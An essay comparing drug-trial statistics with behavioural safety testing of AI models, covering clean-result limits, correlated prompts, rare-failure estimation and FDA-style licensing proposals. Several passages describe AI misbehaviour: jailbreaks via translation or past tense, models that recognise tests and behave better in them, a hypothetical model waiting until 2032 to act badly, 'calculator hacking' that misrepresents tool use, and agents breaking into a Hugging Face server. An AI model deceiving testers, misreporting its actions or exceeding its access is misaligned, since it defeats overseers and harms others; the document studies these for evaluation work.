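In *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011), the philosopher Jeremy Howick argues that reasoning from mechanism can support a treatment, but only if a chain of inferences links the treatment to an outcome that patients care about, has no important gaps, and accounts for the body's complexity. The reasoning behind encainide and flecainide doesn't meet these conditions, because nobody had shown that the extra beats caused the deaths or that the drugs had no other dangerous effects. Hy's law does better, since the step from a liver that can't remove bilirubin to liver failure is short. Howick's conditions are sensible but much easier to apply in hindsight. A cardiologist in 1985 could have believed that the case for suppressing the beats had no important gaps.

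Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that to establish that one thing causes another, researchers normally need evidence that the effect is more common when the cause is present and evidence that a mechanism connects the two. CAST looks like a counterexample, because it convinced doctors that the drugs killed patients although nobody could explain how. Defenders of the thesis reply that researchers need evidence only that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details, and that a good trial can provide that evidence. But then every convincing trial meets both requirements, and we learn little about trials from the thesis.

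Knowledge of mechanism is more useful when the statistical evidence is weak. Doctors in Oslo had only five patients with clots after vaccination, but the antibodies they found greatly strengthened the evidence that the vaccine was the cause. For GLP-1 drugs and sudden vision loss, the studies conflict and nobody has found a mechanism, so there is more reason to doubt that the drugs are the cause.

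In *Hunting Side Effects and Explaining Them* (2014), Barbara Osimani argues that harms need different standards of evidence from benefits, because the usual ranking of evidence is meant to prevent false claims that a treatment works. When the question is whether a drug is dangerous, missing a real harm may be the worse mistake, so Osimani would give more weight to case reports and evidence about mechanism. The FDA already treats harms differently when it applies Hy's law. It would not approve a drug because two patients had recovered, but two cases of jaundice and an argument about how the liver works can be enough to keep one off the market.

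How readily to act on an alarm should depend on what patients lose if it is false. Patients with high blood pressure have many other drugs, so they probably lost little when tasosartan was abandoned. Children in poor countries had no other rotavirus vaccine when the United States gave up RotaShield.

Jacob Stegenga goes further in *Medical Nihilism* (2018), arguing that medical research systematically underestimates harms and that this is one reason to have little confidence in most treatments. Felbamate's trials fit the claim that research underestimates harms, as do the many trials that report harms badly. But in CAST, researchers who hoped to show a benefit soon found a large harm, because they were counting deaths and the drugs caused many. Trials are much worse at detecting harms that are rare or that nobody measures. A treatment's benefit can still outweigh a harm that trials missed,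 as with natalizumab.

### Approving treatments for a handful of patients

Some genetic diseases affect so few people that a randomized trial is impossible. The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (February 2026) addresses such cases. It covers treatments that target a specific genetic condition with a known cause, when only a limited number of patients can provide evidence, and deals mainly with gene editing and RNA-based drugs. "Baby KJ", a child with a very rare disorder called CPS1 deficiency, received one such treatment, a gene-editing therapy made only for him.

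The legal standard for approval stays the same, but the FDA would accept different evidence that a treatment meets it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) lists what a company should show:

- A specific genetic, cellular or molecular fault causes the disease.
- The treatment acts on that fault or on the processes close to it.
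- Researchers know how the disease progresses in untreated patients.
- The treatment reached its target and changed it as intended.
- Patients got better, or their disease followed a milder course.

The first study in humans can be the main evidence for approval, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Researchers may compare patients' health before and after treatment, instead of using a randomized control arm, if they know well enough what would have happened without treatment.

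A few patients can be convincing if the disease is predictable enough. Suppose only 1 in 10 untreated children survives to the age of two, and all five treated children do. If the treatment had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 100,000 (0.1^5). If half of untreated children survived, the chance would be 1 in 32, and luck would be a reasonable explanation. Requiring that patients get better, and not just that the gene is corrected, also guards against the mistake behind encainide and flecainide.

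Such a small study provides almost no evidence about rare harms. If none of five patients suffers a particular harm, the exact 95% upper limit on its rate is 45%. The FDA expects to require companies to collect more safety data after approval, although Arnold & Porter note that the draft gives few details. Even complete data may not help much. If only 50 people ever receive a treatment and none suffers the harm, the upper limit is still about 6%.

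Combining data from similar treatments can help detect some harms. In late October 2026 the FDA published another draft, which would let one application cover many versions of a gene-editing therapy. According to BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals*, a company could add a version for a new mutation without another clinical trial if the version stays within set limits and laboratory tests show adequate safety and activity. Peter Marks, former head of the FDA's centre for biological products, said in 2024 that such therapies could be "99.9% identical", according to BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy*.

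The remaining difference between versions can still matter. Suppose 30 versions each go to 10 patients, and none of the 300 is harmed. The upper limit on the risk is about 1% for a harm caused by something all the versions share, such as the particles that carry the therapy into the liver. But if one version might edit the wrong part of the genome, only the 10 patients who received it count, and the upper limit for that harm is 26%. Researchers need to know how a harm would arise before they can decide which patients to include in *n*.

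It is unclear how strictly the FDA will apply the February draft. Ropes & Gray note that the agency has recently rejected several rare-disease treatments supported by similar evidence. Its new leaders have since dropped a demand for another trial of uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*.

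The framework may also spread beyond rare diseases. Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the FDA's drug centre, said it "could really apply to any diseases, even common", if they met the criteria. Accepting large unknown risks makes sense for a baby who will probably die without treatment, but it would be much harder to justify for a common disease, because thousands of patients could join a trial and millions might later take the drug.

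## Reading a clean behavioural test of an AI model

Developers can inspect every number inside an AI model, but can rarely trace how those numbers produce a particular answer. So they rely heavily on behavioural tests, which judge a model by its outputs or actions. A tester might send a model several hundred *prompts* (typed requests) that ask for help with crimes, and count how often it helps. If it never does, the result is clean, like a drug trial in which nobody suffered the harm researchers were looking for.

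The Nobel-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants regulators to treat AI models like drugs. In November 2026 he told *The Guardian* that companies should have to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before they release it (reported in Tom's Guide, *'We would have been better off never developing it'*). In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the statistics of drug trials to work out how strong such evidence can be. The paper is a single-author preprint from the research labs of the security company APIsec, but the mathematics is elementary and readers can check the main results.

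### How many failures a clean result allows

AdvBench, a widely used test set, contains 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 1 in 173. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 such requests would still have a 59% chance of refusing all 520.

Even if a much larger test finds no failures, many can still occur if enough people use the model. Suppose people have 1.2 billion conversations a week with a model, and each trial in the test is as likely to reveal a failure as each conversation is.

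| Tests, all clean | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible each week |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 173 | 6.9 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 360,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 120 |

At that rate of use, people have 300,000 conversations with the model every two and a half minutes. To bring the limit down to one failure a week, testers would need 3.6 billion clean tests, three times as many as the week's conversations.

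If the failures are rude replies, 12,000 a week is a nuisance. But a single conversation that helps someone make a biological weapon could kill thousands of people, whereas a pill usually harms only the person who takes it.

Testers can count an AI model's harmful answers without a control arm, because the model produced every one of them. A drug trial needs a control arm because a participant's heart attack may have nothing to do with the drug. Testers would also need a control arm to find out whether the model's answers left anyone worse off, since some users would have found the same information elsewhere.

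### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should shift our beliefs. Suppose we think a model's failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or half that, and both seem equally likely. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one. For 520 clean prompts it is

[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 = 0.77

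The chance that the model has the higher rate therefore falls only from 50% to 44%. If the model had failed once, the chance would have risen to 61%.

The same 520 prompts are much more useful for detecting common failures. If the two possible rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the likelihood ratio would be 0.07, and a clean result would lower the probability that the higher rate is the true one from 50% to 7%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. With 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure if the higher rate is above about 1 in 750.

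Even very large tests tell us little about rare failures. Kaur compares each failure rate with half that rate. After 100,000 clean tests, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower falls to one half only if the higher rate is at least 1 in 72,000. If the higher rate is 1 in a million, those tests lower the probability that it is the true one only from 50% to 49%. The figures depend somewhat on the choice of comparison, but if the alternative were a model that never fails, the threshold would still be 1 in 144,000.

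Testers can learn more from a test that separates safe from unsafe models. Suppose an expert spends a week trying to make a model produce something dangerous, and would succeed with 90% of unsafe models but 10% of safe ones. If the expert fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. By Kaur's calculation, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to match this if the possible failure rates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000.

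An expert's high success rate against unsafe models does not by itself make a failed attempt strong evidence of safety. If the expert would also succeed with 85% of safe models, a failed attempt lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to 40%, and five failed attempts are weaker evidence than one by the first expert. Testers therefore need to know how often their method succeeds on a model known to be unsafe and on a safe one. Kaur says laboratories routinely build suitable unsafe models but almost never report the results of testing on them.

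The 90% and 10% figures are invented, and nobody knows whether real testers can do that well. The expert's week also counts as one test, however many prompts it involves, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. The expert finds out whether a determined attacker can make the model fail, which matters most for deliberate misuse, but a company that wants to know how often ordinary users will get dangerous medical advice still has to estimate a rate.

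### Prompts from the same template

The rule of three assumes independent subjects. Testers often write a limited number of templates and fill each one in many ways, for example by attaching the same cover story to a hundred different requests. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse most of the others. Survey statisticians have a standard correction:

effective number of prompts = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

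Here *n* is the number of prompts, *m* is the number in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With 10,000 prompts in 100 groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 10,000/50.5, or about 200. This raises the upper limit from 1 in 3,333 to about 1 in 66. Writing more variants hardly helps, since a million prompts from the same 100 templates would still count as only about 200 independent prompts.

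This correction is rough, particularly when there are no failures. Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives a limit of about 1 in 170 in this example, still nearly 20 times the limit for independent prompts.

Testers can also lose track of what they are counting. Kaur cites the published safety results for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, the share of bad responses could be anywhere from 0.2% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640).

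### Tests that differ from ordinary use

Test prompts can also differ from the prompts a model receives in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that testers can predict how often software will fail in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use. They add that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another.

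Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. By two measures of wording and meaning, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. The difference is partly intentional, because most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. A fairer comparison would use real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

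The gap can matter even if it affects few conversations. Suppose 2% of conversations are of a kind the tests left out, such as very long ones, and the model fails in 1 in 1,000 of those. The overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 50,000, twice the limit from 300,000 clean tests. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, that is at least 24,000 failures. Reweighting can't correct for this, just as it can't correct a drug trial that had no elderly participants.

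Both Hinton and Kaur mention thalidomide as a warning. It is a better example of this problem than of trials being too small, because the birth defects depended on who took the drug.

Testers can choose harder prompts than users would. A clean result then gives a conservative estimate of safety, as a clean drug trial does when participants take more than the approved dose. But it's difficult to know which prompts are harder for a model. Researchers have got models to comply with requests they normally refuse by translating the requests into another language or putting them in the past tense, changes that would hardly fool a person.

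Whoever judges the answers can also miss failures. If the judge recognizes 80% of them, the upper limit on the failure rate from 300,000 clean tests rises only slightly, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 80,000. But the tests put no limit on how often a kind of failure occurs if the judge never recognizes it, as might happen with a subtle security flaw in a program the model wrote.

A model may also recognize a test and behave better in it than in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this, because the model would behave well in those too.

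### New versions and identical copies

A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, so each new patient adds to the evidence about it. AI companies change their models often, and a change that fixes one failure can cause another. Littlewood and Strigini say the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be running the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Strictly speaking, *n* goes back to zero with each new version, and it can also go back to zero when a company connects an unchanged model to new tools. Libnanews' *AI* notes that a model that only writes text cannot do the same things as a software agent, so a useful test report has to state which version the testers examined and under what conditions.

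A good record with earlier versions helps a little. If a company's last *n* products all met some safety standard and we knew nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After eight successes, the formula gives a 90% chance that the next model is safe. A 1 in 10 chance of an unsafe model is far too high if the failure could kill many people. The formula also assumes that the next model resembles the previous ones, which is doubtful if the next model is much more capable.

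Copies of a model differ far less than patients do. When a drug kills 1 in 10,000 people, it is often because their bodies differ from other people's in some way. All copies of a model have the same faults, so a prompt that makes one copy fail will probably work on the rest. The failure rate therefore holds only while people keep sending the same mix of prompts. If a failure happens once in a million conversations and someone posts a prompt online that reliably causes it, people can then cause it as often as they want.

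Companies could use a second model to check the first, but the benefit may be smaller than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even programs written separately tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose 1% of dangerous requests are difficult, and each model misses a random tenth of those and none of the others. Each model then misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and both miss 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the 1 in a million that both would miss if their errors were independent across all dangerous requests.

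### What testers can do that drug researchers can't

Testing a model is usually much cheaper than testing a drug. If each prompt costs one cent to run and judge, 300,000 prompts cost $3,000, while a pivotal drug trial can cost $30 million or more. Testers also don't have to recruit patients or wait a year for results. Tests where a model works for hours on a complicated task cost more, so testers can run fewer of them.

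Testers can also give identical copies of a model two prompts that differ by one word, a comparison that is impossible with patients. Many models' outputs are partly random, so testers may have to repeat each prompt many times, but they don't have to worry that the copies differed from the start, as two groups of patients can.

Testers can compare an old version of a model with a new one in the same way. Kaur calculates that they need about 4,670 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, they would detect it only 23% of the time. Running the larger number is practical when the test is automated.

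When a model does fail, testers can repeat the prompt and remove parts of it until they find what triggered the failure. Doctors could not run similar repeated tests of felbamate on a patient whose bone marrow had failed.

Tests also put far fewer people at risk than drug trials do, although some can harm outsiders. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents carrying out a task broke into a server at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*.

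### What software engineers found in 1993

If tests are so easy to run, testers could try running billions of them. Engineers faced a similar question about software that flies aircraft, which often had to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing catastrophically per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered what it would take to confirm such a rate through black-box testing, which means giving the software inputs and checking its outputs.

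They took a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average it would run for about 10 billion hours before failing, which is more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because testing finds the most frequent faults first. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program in which engineers had removed six faults. They estimated that the engineers would have had to remove 23 to reach the required rate, and that finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A company that retrains its model after every failure in testing may likewise be left with many rare faults.

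Testing faster than real time helps if people use the system rarely. At ten tests a second, Butler and Finelli's method would take 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, but over a million years for one that receives ten a second. The imaginary model with 1.2 billion conversations a week has about 2,000 a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. If we know nothing about a system beforehand and it runs for a time *t₀* without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

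*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

A system that has run for some number of hours without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. If we count conversations instead of hours, a model with 300,000 clean tests has an even chance of failing within its next 300,000 conversations, and only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting through 1.2 billion conversations without a failure.

Someone with good reasons to expect a very low failure rate could be more optimistic, but most of their confidence would then come from those reasons rather than from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system needs an even chance of lasting a million hours, but engineers can test it for only a thousand, so they have to believe almost all of the claim before testing begins.

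Cheap computing has since made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this, but say that doubts then shift to whether the test set-up is realistic and the judge of the results is reliable. They also say that some readers wrongly credit them with a fixed limit on what tests can show, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

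### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Hinton set out his proposal on a podcast in autumn 2026. He said a drug company must convince the FDA before selling a new drug, which takes "about a billion dollars worth of work", and that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI". Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* says that companies currently decide for themselves when a model is ready.

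The report *Certified Safe* (2024) urged serious consideration of requiring approval for the most advanced models, but it recommended several preparatory steps before a regulator imposed that requirement.

Other proposals focus on who does the testing. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that AI companies can't test their own products independently because they face too much commercial pressure, and contrasts them with drug companies, which must run trials under the FDA's rules. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because drug companies also run their own trials, and the FDA learned how ChemoCentryx had handled its avacopan data only years after approving the drug. Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Trump and Biden administrations on AI, have called on Congress to require outside audits of AI companies' safety claims, according to Tom's Hardware's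 *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026).

A regulator could also copy the FDA's phases by letting a company release a model to a few users first. If 1% of the 1.2 billion weekly conversations went to a new model, it would have 12 million real conversations in its first week, 40 times as many as the 300,000 tests. If none failed and the company could recognize every failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 in 4 million. This could work well for failures that harm one person at a time. It makes much less sense for a failure that could kill thousands, because nobody should have to wait for the first case to find out about it.

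Alan Al-Qareh, an AI commentator quoted in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, objects that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while an AI model becomes obsolete in six months. A model that waited years for a licence would be out of date by its release. He also expects that only the largest companies could afford to comply with licensing rules. He would prefer to make AI companies liable for harm and require them to buy insurance.

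The worry about small companies is reasonable, but the ten years and the billion dollars mostly reflect the difficulty of experimenting on people. A regulator could review a large set of automated tests in far less time. Insurers would face the same statistical problem, because they too have to estimate how often a rare failure will happen. Hinton objects to relying on liability because people sued over thalidomide only after it had injured children.

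In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the US National Economic Council, compared a planned executive order on AI to the FDA's system. In *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, Görgen (2026) reports that the leaked draft was voluntary and expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. President Trump still postponed signing it, saying that it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Görgen also objects that the draft gave classified testing to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, instead of a civilian regulator.

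In early July the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Two weeks later, PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) described reports that the White House was exploring an AI safety regulator. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it by September.

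The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to report serious incidents. Libnanews notes that this does not certify every application as safe.

Regulators could ask for better reporting without first creating a licensing system. Kaur wants companies to publish, for each kind of harm, the number of tests and failures, how closely the prompts were related, and the upper limit on the failure rate. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of failures and tests, and none with enough information to correct for related prompts.

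## Estimating AI failures too rare to sample directly

If a model fails once in a million conversations, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of showing the failure. Researchers can sometimes estimate such a rate without running millions of tests, but they have to make an assumption about how the model behaves. The estimate's reliability depends mostly on whether that assumption holds for the worst failures.

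### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A model's answers are partly random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on the thousandth attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

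A refused prompt can therefore still carry some risk, and testers can measure it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among a much larger number of prompts:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt.
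2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts that people will send.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. In this theory, the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives a straight line.

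Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should then produce the failure with a probability of about 10^−1.78, or once in 60 attempts, even though every prompt in the test looked safe.

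Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts for instructions on how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. A company could use forecasts this accurate to detect a problem, but not to show that a failure rate is below a strict limit.

Most of these forecasts also predicted the chance of the model writing one particular sentence, which takes little computation, but a model can word the same dangerous instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key ingredient, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether at least one prompt would produce such an answer more than half the time.

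The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test and that people will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. Jones and colleagues checked the method on sets of prompts up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the line to a million times the size of the test, and nobody can check the result in advance. Attackers also change their prompts when the first ones don't work, so their prompts may differ from the testers' prompts.

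### Making failures common and correcting for it

Testers can also draw answers from a source that fails often, and then give each failure less weight to make up for this. The method is called *importance sampling*, and it resembles reweighting a drug trial in which one age group is overrepresented. If the testers draw answers *x* from an altered model, the original model's failure rate is

average of [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

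Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered one does. The last term, *h*(*x*), is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose an altered model gives 50 harmful answers out of 100, and is 5,000 times as likely as the original model to give each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. That makes 0.01 failures in 100 answers, so the original model's failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Testing the original model directly would take about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure.

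Angell and colleagues make the altered model by comparing the original model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding the average difference to its activity while it answers. This makes it more willing to help with harmful requests. If the altered model differs too much from the original, the weights become erratic, so they either mix in the original model at each word or switch to it after the first few. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

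They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. When they asked the model Phi-4 how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was about 5 in a trillion. When they asked for ways to "belittle" someone based on their gender, it was 1.5 in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 ordinary answers is too small to confirm the lower figure, but a tester who tried only the first wording would clearly have got the wrong impression of the risk.

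The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. For example, the original might give one kind of harmful answer once in 100,000 times and another kind once in 10,000. If the alteration makes the first kind common but leaves the second kind's rate unchanged, there is a 95% chance that the second kind never appears in 500 answers from the altered model. The testers would then estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is 11 times as high, and they couldn't detect the error from their results.

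This method also requires the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Companies usually keep the weights of their most powerful models secret, so outside testers can't use the method without the companies' help.

Researchers can apply importance sampling to prompts instead of answers. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied three tiny models, with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often random text would make a model choose a particular next *token* (a word or piece of a word), for tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text to learn the true probabilities, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

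The best methods searched for text that made the chosen token more likely, then corrected their estimates for the bias this introduced. They outperformed ordinary sampling and methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity. But they work only if the search finds text that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that gives a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave as if they were random.

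### Moving towards failure in steps

*Subset simulation*, which Au and Beck introduced in engineering in 2001, breaks one rare event into several more common ones. Testers run 100 random prompts, score how bad each answer is, and keep the ten prompts with the worst answers. They make small random changes to those ten until they have 100 prompts at that level. They keep a changed prompt only if its answer is at least as bad as the tenth worst of the original 100. They repeat this process until many of the answers count as failures.

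Suppose a tenth of the prompts pass each of four steps, and 30% of the prompts at the last level cause a failure. The failure rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000

Subset simulation here takes 100 runs at the start and 90 at each of the four later levels, or 460 in all. Ordinary testing would need about 100,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Both estimates would be rough, with a standard error of about 60% of the true rate, though the error from subset simulation is usually somewhat larger because the new prompts are variations on the old ones and so are not independent.

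Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built RareTrap, which does this without access to a model's weights. It turns random numbers into 40-token prompts, using the vocabulary of a second, often smaller model. They tested ten open models for two faults that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens, and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. They also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for very long answers.

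With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest 10% of the first 1,000 answers had at least 878 tokens each. This cut-off rose to 1,719 tokens at the next level and 8,118 at the one after. About a third of the prompts at the last level led to 20,000 tokens or more, so the estimated rate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 runs. That many ordinary runs would have produced about one such answer. GPT-5.4 had a rate of 1.3% at its highest reasoning effort.

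Eshra and colleagues advertise RareTrap estimates from as few as 200 runs, but that figure is for faults that occurred at least 10% of the time, which RareTrap simply counts. Rarer faults took 1,900 to 3,700 runs. In four comparisons, the average estimates agreed with ordinary sampling, but the researchers make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

They also warn that their figures are not estimates of how often these faults occur in ordinary use. Users rarely send a chatbot 40 random tokens, and the results depend heavily on how the random prompts are built. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano gave very long answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.9% of those built from another model's.

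This method works unusually well for answer length, because an answer can't reach 20,000 tokens without first passing 8,000. Help with a biological weapon may have no such stages. If a model almost always refuses but very occasionally complies in full, testers have no intermediate answers to start from.

### Replaying real conversations

A company can learn little from artificial prompts about what its customers will experience. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI instead tests a new model on conversations that people had with an older one. OpenAI removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for problems such as lying about the use of tools. If 20 of 100,000 replies have a problem,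 OpenAI predicts the same rate after release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Among problems whose rate changed substantially, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

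However, for GPT-5.4 the simulation's predictions were on average no better than assuming that failure rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues think most of their largest errors arose because the simulation did not fully reproduce the conditions the model would run in, and they expect this to improve.

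Replaying conversations helps with models that recognize tests. When asked to tell tests from ordinary use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. In every group of standard tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations as tests.

Models that act on computers are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do real damage. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to imitate the files and programs that the new one would use. With enough background information for the imitation, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

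But realistic conversations do not make rare failures easier to find. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure problems that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a model fails once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including a failure. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely and correcting the estimate for this, which would be a form of importance sampling. Testers would first have to know which conversations those are.

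The method also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. A more capable model may attract new uses that don't appear in the old conversations.

### When the worst failure has a different cause

Hy's law lets doctors use jaundice to estimate the risk of liver failure because the same damage can lead to both. Extrapolation and subset simulation need a similar connection between a model's milder failures and its worst failure, and importance sampling needs a way to make that failure more common. Doctors have counted how often jaundice leads to death, but nobody has comparable figures for AI models.

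Suppose 1 in 50,000 prompts contains a phrase that always makes a model fail, for reasons unrelated to its other mistakes. A test of 900 prompts has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, and the line testers fit to the other prompts will not reflect it. The phrase has an 83% chance of appearing at least once in 90,000 prompts. Subset simulation does no better if prompts close to the phrase get ordinary answers.

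The most worrying case is a model that deliberately behaves well during testing. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its answers need not get worse as 2032 approaches, so replaying conversations from 2026 would probably not reveal the problem, however realistic they were.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a model planning to do something terrible only in real use would still occasionally mistake a test for real use. Its chance of doing something terrible in a test might be far too small to observe, but would be much higher than that of a model with no such plan. A rough estimate of this chance could therefore be enough to tell the two apart, if researchers could calculate it without finding a prompt that causes the failure.

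The center hopes to do this by analysing the model's internal structure. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, and each occurs once in a million times, its probability is

10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18

Researchers could estimate the three rates from about 3 million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18. But if one hidden cause produces all three conditions, the probability of catastrophe is 1 in a million, a trillion times what it would be if the conditions were independent. So researchers must show from the model's structure that they are independent.

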